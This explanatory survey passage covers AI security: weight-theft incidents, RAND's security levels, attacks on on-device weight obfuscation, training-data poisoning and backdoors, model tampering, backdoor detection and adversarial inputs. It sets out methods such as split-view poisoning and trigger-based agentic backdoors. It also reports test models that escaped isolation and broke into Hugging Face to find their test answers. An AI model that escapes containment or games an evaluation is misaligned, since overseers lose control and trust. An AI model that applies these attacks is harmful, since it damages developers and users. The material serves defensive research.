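In some recent breaches, people used these routes to take confidential information other than weights. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that in early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work and took details of the company's designs. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public. The best-known insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. Jones (2026)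 describes it as the first AI-related economic espionage case and says that Ding took confidential documents about chip design.

In April 2026, a private Discord group exploited weaknesses at suppliers to begin using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group found the model by combining this person's credentials with information from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access more than two weeks later. Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment. The reports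 describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

A developer that rents computers also depends on the security of the company that owns them. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the cloud provider that hosts them, and that Anthropic is therefore unlikely to withstand a corporate espionage team at one of its providers. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second rests on a judgement about the providers' defences, not a test of them.

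### Few confirmed leaks

Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked. Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had shared with outside researchers, appeared online in March 2023. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak and blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in at the developer.

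This short list is weak evidence that weights are safe, because intruders working for states often go unnoticed for years. Many national-security experts also told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system can probably stop, and lists the minimum measures its experts thought necessary for each level. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

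| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
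| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL4 also calls for *confidential computing*, in which special hardware protects data even while a processor is working on it. Experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for commercial use in 2024. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

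The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed most about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major state. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND doesn't say which level any particular model needs, so a developer can adopt the scale without committing to a specific level.

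### What developers claim, and who has checked

Developers now base other safety claims on the security of their weights. In August 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun saying their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Filters on an API can't stop someone who runs a stolen copy, so all four also claim that their security keeps extremists from getting the weights.

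The public commitments are less specific than RAND's lists. Anthropic says it has implemented its own ASL-3 standard, which is supposed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Google DeepMind recommends protection roughly equivalent to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do. AI Lab Watch criticizes DeepMind for giving no details of its plans and for repeatedly stressing that they are only recommendations. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the policy now requires protection against insiders and names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, though this doesn't mean Anthropic claims to have reached SL4.

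Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at about SL3, which would leave their weights exposed to theft by states, but this is one author's estimate. RAND's own follow-up report, on protecting the research insights behind a model, says only that most leading developers "might" already be taking the measures needed for the lower levels.

Outsiders have checked very little of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists controls against weight theft among its safeguards and describes them in an appendix. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluation organisation METR, covers the report's section on automated research but not weight security. In April Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of these reports. According to Zvi's *Anthropic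 Risk Report*, the trust had not requested one for the August report. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks of five leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. No published audit appears to place any of these developers at a particular RAND level.

Developers have a fair reason to keep some details of their defences private, and RAND recommends such secrecy at SL4. But RAND also recommends giving an elite outside team access to the design and code at SL3, so a company can have its defences seriously tested without publishing those details.

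### Attackers with AI tools

RAND's levels assume that skill is scarce, and AI systems are making it less so. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in an environment it had isolated from the internet. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* describes how the models escaped by finding a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected them to package downloads. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the answers to their test rather than weights.

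The break-in combined several of the attack routes RAND describes against a company whose business is storing models. It began with a failure of isolation, one of the main protections at the higher levels. Anthropic's policy has no formal threat category for offensive cyber skills, but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies these skills as the biggest reason for changes in that report, including changes to its appendix on weight security.

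### Models on customers' devices

A company that puts its model on customers' phones or laptops gives anyone who has one of those devices a chance to copy the weights. It may still want to, because the model answers faster and the customer's data stays on the device. One way to protect the weights is a *trusted execution environment*, an area of the processor that even the device's operating system cannot read. Intel and Arm both make these environments, but the environments have too little memory and are too slow to run a whole language model.

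Designers therefore have the secure area do the light calculations and pass the heavy matrix multiplications to the device's graphics processor (GPU), which the owner can inspect. The secure area scrambles the weights before sending them and unscrambles the results that come back.

Suppose a layer has two columns of weights, (1, 2) and (3, 1), and receives the input (1, 1). The correct outputs are 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4. The secure area multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them, so the GPU receives (15, 5) and (2, 4) and the owner of the device never sees the true weights. The GPU returns 20 and 6, and the secure area swaps these back and divides by 2 and 5 to get 3 and 4.

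This scrambling is weak if the company made its private model by fine-tuning a public one. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so the public model may have columns such as (1, 2.1) and (3.1, 0.9). The scrambled column (15, 5) points in almost the same direction as (3.1, 0.9). Their cosine similarity is 0.999, where 1 means identical directions. The other public column's similarity to (15, 5) is only 0.69, so the attacker can tell where the scrambled column belongs. Shrinking it to the length of its public counterpart gives (3.06, 1.02), close to the secret (3, 1).

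### How far scrambling can go

Real schemes add masks as well. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the scrambling in seven published schemes always takes the form

(W + S + L) · D · Π

where W is the weight matrix, D rescales its columns and Π reorders them. S changes a few scattered entries. L changes many entries but has only a few independent columns (a low rank, r). These operations are popular because the secure area can undo them cheaply. None of them hides the directions of the columns well.

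The paper's attack, Collapse, assumes that the attacker controls the device, records everything that reaches the GPU, and can identify the public base model. The attacker can also query the private model to collect labelled examples, up to 1% of the size of its original training set. The attack also assumes that the secure area works perfectly. The secure area periodically changes the scrambling, which gives the attacker several versions of the same weights.

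1. Collapse first works out which columns match across versions, using the same idea of rank that revealed the width of OpenAI's models. It takes k columns from each of two versions. If they come from the same k secret columns, all 2k together contain only k + 2r independent directions, because each version's mask adds r. Every mismatch adds another.
2. It compares four aligned versions to find the directions that the masks L occupy, and subtracts them.
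3. It matches the remaining columns to the public model, estimates their lengths, replaces suspicious entries with public ones, and fine-tunes the result on the labelled examples.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on four models with between 86 million and 1.54 billion weights, which they had trained to classify text or images. They attacked five published schemes and one that combined all four operations.

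| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy of the attacker's model |
|---|---|
| The public model | 62.5% |
| The scrambled weights, used as they are | 40–41% |
| The scrambled weights, after Collapse | 90–91% |
| The private model's true weights | 91.1% |

In every row, the attacker also fine-tunes on the same small set of examples. Scrambling therefore barely slows a competent thief, though it does stop a naive one. The evidence comes from single runs on fairly small models that choose among fixed answers, so it applies less to models that write long texts. It is still strong evidence against these schemes because they all failed in much the same way.

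Changing the scrambling more often can help the attacker, since each change provides another version to compare. Hiding which public model the company used may not help much either, because researchers have developed ways to identify a model's base. Training a model from scratch would deprive the attacker of the public columns needed for the last step, but few companies can afford it.

The paper also proposes a stronger scheme that mixes columns with each other and rows with each other. It takes about as long to run as the best earlier scheme and cuts the attacker's average accuracy to 62.2%, no better than starting from the public model. But the scrambled weights still helped the attacker on one sentiment task, where accuracy was 67% with them and 51% without them. Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme only against the existing version of Collapse and do not claim that the scheme is secure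 in general. An attack designed for the new scheme might do better.

### Hardware side channels

The secrecy of even a perfect scrambling scheme depends on the hardware, which leaks information as it runs. A *side-channel attack* infers secrets from physical traces such as timing, power use or memory traffic. Zhou and colleagues don't test these attacks but list several that researchers have demonstrated. DeepSteal uses Rowhammer, which accesses some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The pattern of flips reveals parts of the weights. The Hermes attack reads the traffic between a computer's main processor and its GPU. HyperTheft recovers weights from a trusted execution environment by watching how its encrypted memory changes, without breaking the encryption.

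Side-channel attacks are easiest for someone who owns the device or shares the machine, so they are a greater worry for models on phones than for those in a guarded data centre. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible these attacks are against a developer. RAND still includes countermeasures at SL5, such as adding noise to a machine's emissions and making every answer take the same time to compute.

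## How can a model be corrupted before it is put to use?

Attackers who want to change what a model does can start before anyone uses it, by poisoning its training data. They can also tamper with a finished model by editing its weights or hiding malicious code in the file that holds them.

### What a poisoner can achieve

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this by mixing gibberish, or text that switches language, into the training data of language models of four sizes and measuring how well each one predicts clean text. The harm depends on the model's size and how far its training has progressed. Few attackers would choose this aim, since a developer is likely to notice that the model performs badly and can look for the cause.

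A targeted error is harder to notice because the model fails only on inputs the attacker has picked. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) replaced 1,000 pictures in a dataset of about 400 million (0.00025%), then trained a model on it to match images to captions. The model misidentified the image they had chosen in 60% of cases. In a second test, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen image as unsuitable for work more than 90% of the time.

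The third aim is a backdoor, which stays hidden until the attacker supplies the trigger. A simple spam filter shows why a backdoor can need so few examples. The filter adds up the weights it has given to the words in an email and treats a positive total as spam. Suppose an attacker gets some emails into the training set that read like spam, contain the made-up word "zorvex", and are labelled "not spam". The weights of the ordinary words in each email add up to 4. If training moves in steps of size one and the other weights stay fixed, each poisoned email lowers the weight of "zorvex" by the filter's current estimate of the probability that the email is spam. The total falls from 4 to 3.0, 2.1, 1.2, 0.4 and then −0.2, so after five emails, spam that contains the word gets through.

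Clean emails never contain "zorvex", so training the filter on them never pushes the word's weight back up, whether there are a thousand of them or a million. Language models are much more complicated, because each weight takes part in many tasks and clean training can disturb what the model learned from the poisoned documents. But the example makes it less surprising that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the data.

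### Buying a place in the training data

For years, researchers who studied poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training set. Carlini and colleagues describe a way for an outsider to do it, which they call *split-view poisoning*. LAION-400M, like many large image datasets, is only a list of web addresses with captions, so anyone who wants to train on it must download the pictures again, perhaps years after the curators looked at them. Some of the domain names have expired by then, and an attacker can buy them and serve different pictures from the same addresses.

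Researchers calculated that someone spending $60 a year on expired domains could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it came out in August 2022, because domains had expired during the nearly one year its curators spent collecting it. Expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total hosted 0.1% of its images. To find out whether people were still downloading such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only error messages.

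Their other attack, *frontrunning*, exploits the schedule of Wikipedia's snapshots, which developers use as training data. Wikipedia takes these snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and processes the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when a given page will be copied and make a false edit just beforehand. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the false edit remains in the snapshot.

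A *cryptographic hash* is a straightforward remedy for split-view poisoning. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one bit of that file. If the curator publishes a hash for every image, downloaders can discard any that no longer match. The curators of six of the ten datasets added such checks after the researchers warned them, but three datasets released later did not include them. Curators have a reason to be reluctant, because the check also rejects an image that its owner has merely resized. By August 2022, LAION-400M's addresses returned 183 million images that differed measurably from the originals, so strict checking would have discarded nearly half the dataset. A hash also can't help if an image was already poisoned when the curator first looked at it. Carlini and colleagues suggest countering frontrunning by taking snapshots in random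 order or holding edits back until moderators have had time to review them.

Wikipedia makes up a small part of a language model's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. It follows such comments through the steps that turn Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, into training data.

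| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| It passes the filters for English | 40.4% |
| It passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All five | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset must try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million to allow for lower rates. The attack would take less work than the 190,000 figure suggests, because it includes pages without comment sections, which an attacker would skip. The attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments. However, the researchers posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming anyone, so their estimate leaves out spam protection that doesn't show in a page's code. They also tested only one set of filters,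 the one used for the open dataset Dolma 3. Its makers publish their filters, so an attacker can test a comment on them before posting it.

Graf and colleagues also found that poisoning through online advertisements does not work, because the text of an advert does not appear in the version of the page that crawlers save. Some developers now use another model to rewrite web text before training. This rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions from the poisoned pages but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

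### Why 250 documents were enough

Until recently, researchers measured poison as a percentage of the training data. This was reassuring because it implied that an attacker would need more poisoned samples to corrupt a larger model, which trains on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, with the largest experiments of their kind at the time. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

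The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup three times with different random numbers, for a total of 72 models.

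Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. To test whether this worked, the researchers compared the *perplexity* of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, and an increase of 50 already indicated visibly degraded text.

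With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every size. With 100, the attack did not succeed. The 13-billion-parameter model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it made no clear difference. The share of poison was tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the largest model's training data

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the earlier work on web datasets that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a typical training set. That is more than a thousand times the share that corrupted their largest model.

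The pattern held in two further settings. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on. They then poisoned the fine-tuning data for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger would make the models answer harmful requests. On the Llama model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

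So attacks may get easier as models grow, because the developer of a larger model gathers text from more places while the attacker still needs only a few hundred documents. But the backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show how many documents a more useful backdoor would take. When the researchers kept training the German-switching model on clean data, its backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

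### From gibberish to harmful actions

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether poisoned data can teach a model to take a harmful action, and whether that behaviour survives later training on clean data. Souly and colleagues had left both questions open. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then in three further stages on clean data. This produced *agents*, which carry out a user's requests by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that program at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

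One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker must plant somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths occur naturally on the computers of a company called Anthropic, so the attacker need not do anything after training. The table gives the share of prompts for which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

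| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks. The poison's effect depended heavily on its form. Imitation transcripts, which show an assistant answering the trigger with the command, had little effect on the finished agent (3.2% with the file-path trigger at the largest size). The 92.7% result came from ordinary-looking documents that stated the connection as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding more easily than it corrects a belief. This is bad for defenders, because ordinary-looking documents are harder to filter out than fake transcripts, which could be removed fairly easily.

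These attacks used far more poison than the 250-document attack, since 0.1% of this dataset is 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, in a single run, the rare-character trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full dose in the same setup. If longer texts survive filtering as well as Graf and colleagues' comments did, getting 500,000 documents into the dataset would require more than 12 million comments. Implanting a harmful action that persists through clean training therefore seems to take far more poison than making a model produce gibberish, though a 1.4% success rate could still be useful to an attacker targeting a popular agent.

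Graf and colleagues got a different result on persistence. They poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a dose of 0.1%, the largest base model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, only 2.6 points remained. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments they kept more. The studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why. One possible reason is that clean text contains many opinions about Boeing, which can counteract the poison, but nothing that contradicts a rule about an odd trigger.

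All of this evidence comes from laboratories, and it shows that poisoning a web-scale dataset is feasible, but not that anyone has done it. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that someone had bought expired domains and replaced the images, and found one match, a domain speculator serving adverts. The 2026 follow-ups are also simulations and controlled experiments.

### Tampering with a finished model

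Attackers have already tampered with downloadable models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from malicious behaviour in its weights. The code is ordinary malware, which attackers often hide in Pickle files because these can run code when loaded. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), investigators have found many malicious models on Hugging Face, some of them used for phishing. Hugging Face scans uploads against lists of permitted and forbidden operations, but such lists are never complete.

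Altered weights contain no code for a malware scanner to find. Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this in *PoisonGPT*. They used a published editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to make GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon.

Suppose a layer with the weight matrix W turns the vector k, which stands for "first man on the moon", into a vector that leads to the answer "Armstrong". The attacker wants the output t, which leads to "Gagarin". If k has length one, the edited matrix

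W′ = W + (t − Wk)·kᵀ

does this exactly, because W′k = Wk + (t − Wk) = t. Any input at right angles to k gives the same output as before, since its product with kᵀ is zero. With W as the 2×2 identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and t = (0, 1), the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as the attacker wants, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1). In a real model, different subjects are not perfectly at right angles, so ROME chooses the edit that disturbs other inputs least.

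Huynh and Hardouin put the edited model on Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", dropping the h from EleutherAI. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. They take this as evidence that benchmarks can't detect such edits. They are probably right, but ToxiGen tests for hateful language and would not be expected to reveal a mistake about the moon, though a history quiz might have. The stronger argument is that a tester would have to guess which fact to ask about. Huynh and Hardouin were also promoting their own product for tracing where models come from. According to the AI Incident Database, they did state on their page that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but not that they had tampered with it.

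An attacker can also insert a backdoor after training by changing a small number of the model's weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) studied such backdoors in 18 models with up to 31.3 billion parameters. An attacker can do this with a copy of the weights and a way to get the altered version to users, without needing the training data or a large computing budget.

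### What file formats, hashes and signatures can prove

The simplest protection against malicious code is a file format that cannot contain any. *Safetensors* files hold only the weights and a description of their layout, so opening one does not run code. Where people still need Pickle files, tools such as *PickleBall* (2025) aim to make loading them safer. Neither measure protects against tampering with the weights.

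Users can detect later changes to the weights by computing the hash of their copy and comparing it with the one the developer published. This fails if the attacker controls the page where the hash appears, as Huynh and Hardouin did. A *digital signature* ties the hash to a particular publisher. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed it.

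| Problem | Safe format | Hash | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the file | Prevents it | Detects it if someone added it after release | Detects it if someone added it after release |
| Weights altered after release | No help | Detects it, if the published hash is genuine | Detects it |
| Look-alike publisher | No help | No help | Detects it, if users check whose key it is |
| Poisoned training data | No help | No help | No help |

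A developer who has unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data will still sign the backdoored model, and the signature will be valid. The signature proves who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the weights were produced.

It would be better to prove that particular weights came from particular data and code. Huynh and Hardouin point out that this is hard to do by repeating the training, because small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to get identical weights, and retraining a large model would often cost too much anyway. An AI bill of materials can list the datasets a developer says it used, but it does not establish that the data were clean. Huynh and Hardouin's proposed product would use secure hardware to certify which data and code went into a training run, but the certified data could still be poisoned.

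### Looking for corruption afterwards

A developer who suspects poisoning can search the training data, but web datasets are far too large for people to read, so the search must rely on automatic filters. An attacker can respond by planting more poisoned documents. If a filter catches 60% of them, an attacker who plants 250 gets 100 through, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who plants 1,000 gets 400 through, which is enough. To let only 100 through, the filter would have to catch 90% of 1,000 documents or 96% of 2,500. Filters also have little to detect in documents that state a false rule in plain prose. Graf and colleagues therefore propose judging text by its source, for example by stripping out comments or by comparing successive copies of a page and distrusting what is new. All these defenses require access to the training data, so a buyer who has only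 the model cannot use them.

Testing the model's behaviour needs only black-box access, but it reveals poisoning only if a test happens to include the trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion sequences of three tokens. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about a thousand years. Tests of ability don't reveal poisoning either, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored as well as clean ones.

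Real backdoors are less exact than this calculation assumes, and Microsoft's multi-stage scanner uses that to detect them. Its researchers found that part of a trigger, sometimes a single token, is often enough to set off the behaviour. They also found that a backdoored model tends to have memorised the poisoned examples.

1. It prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data, including the trigger.
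2. It picks out strings that stand out in these fragments.
3. It adds each string to ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a backdoor. One sign is that the model attends to the string almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Another is a collapse in *entropy*, the uncertainty about what comes next. If eight continuations are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one is certain, it is zero.
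4. It ranks the strings by how suspicious they are.

Microsoft tested this method on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it works well, with few false alarms. The method needs the model's weights, so customers of a hosted model can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. For example, a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways is harder to reconstruct.

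Backdoors whose trigger is a topic may also escape detection. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model that changes its behaviour when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested only the idea that a model will leak its trigger, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but the scanner's later stages cannot work without that leak.

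*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another approach, which looks for triggers without running the model. A statistic ranks every token in the vocabulary by the traces that fine-tuning left in the weights. The researcher fixed the rule before creating the test cases, which makes the result more believable. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But when the attacker knew where in the network the method looked and adapted the training to evade it, the method failed in all 16 cases, and the backdoors were no less effective. The weights still held traces of the trigger, so a better statistic might recover it, though an attacker could then adapt again.

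A scanner must also be able to recognise a clean model as clean. Tanveer's scanner, which combines several kinds of evidence, labelled four of five tampered models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean ones. The "backdoored" label is therefore informative, since only tampered models received it, but a model labelled "suspicious" could be either clean or tampered with.

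Once investigators know a trigger, they can study how it works inside the network. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. It finds internal features that separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. Some of these features only register the trigger and do not control the response, so suppressing them would not necessarily disable the backdoor. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch, which could help repair a model whose trigger is already known.

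On this evidence, scanning the weights is the best option for someone who has downloaded a model, but a clean result mainly shows that the model lacks the kinds of backdoor the scanner was built to find. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent is allowed to do and checking risky commands before it runs them, because these measures work whatever triggers the backdoor.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

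*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models no practical scanner for backdoors can exist. In its example, a bank pays a dishonest outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to deliver a model that passes every test the bank can run, and then to sell rejected applicants a tiny change to their forms that gets them approved.

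An honest trainer would produce a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. A dishonest trainer instead produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can take any input x and find a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

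The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. In simplified form, the trainer adds a check to the model:

h̃(x) = −h(x) if the last digits of x are a valid signature on the rest of x

h̃(x) = h(x) otherwise

The company can sign an application by changing insignificant digits, such as the pennies in the loan amount. Nobody else can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find even one application on which h̃ and h disagree. This hides the backdoor only from people who can query the model but can't see inside it. Someone who read the model's code could notice the signature check, although they still couldn't forge a signature.

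The second construction survives full inspection. It concerns *random Fourier features*, a method in which the first layer of the model is random and training sets only the layer above it. Each unit in the first layer computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g is a random vector and b a random number. The dishonest trainer draws the vectors g so that they look random but share a hidden pattern. For a secret vector s, the product g·s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. A unit that computed cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 now computes cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81. When all the units change sign, so does their weighted sum, and the model gives the opposite answer.

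To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to notice that the vectors g are not truly random. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The bank can't detect the backdoor even if it has the architecture, weights, training data and random numbers. They also give a similar construction for random networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

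Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some classifiers can carry backdoors that nobody can detect. This does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable, and scanners have found many ordinary ones. The proofs that hold even when the whole model can be inspected cover two simple kinds of model, but not deep networks whose layers all change in training, such as today's language models. It may be possible to extend the result to these networks, but the paper leaves this open.

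The theorem also assumes a malicious trainer who controls the random numbers or the model's code. Someone who posts comments on web pages controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable, because existing methods can pick up the statistical traces they leave. So the theorem matters most to an organisation that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, and much less to a developer who is worried about poisoned data from the web.

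A buyer can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. The buyer can add random noise to every input, which masks the small change that activates the backdoor. This requires knowing roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who expects the noise can prepare a larger one. The buyer can also train the delivered model a little more, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive this. The most reliable method is to stop the trainer from choosing the random numbers. The bank can supply them itself and require a mathematical proof that the company used them and followed the agreed procedure. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. The bank must also know in advance which procedure it wants, and it may not if it hired the company for its expertise.

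## How can a running model be manipulated through its inputs?

An attacker can make a model fail by crafting its input, even if nobody has tampered with the model. Adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that ordinary training leaves, whereas a backdoor works only if someone has planted its trigger. Prompt injection exploits the way applications mix text from different sources before passing it to a language model.

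### Small changes that add up

Suppose an attacker has a photograph that a model classifies correctly. To the model, the photograph is a list of numbers x, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. The attacker looks for a change η that makes the model's error as large as possible while altering no number by more than a small amount ε:

maximise loss( f(x + η; w), y ) subject to |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

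The attacker uses the same loss that the developer used in training, but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to show why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose a model takes 1,000 input values, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". With ε = 0.01, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every value that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001, but they all push in the same direction, so together they lower it by

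1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

A photograph that scored 0.4 now scores −0.6, so the model classifies it as a dog. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.03. This is why a model can classify a grainy picture correctly and still misclassify one that looks clean.

### Finding the changes in a neural network

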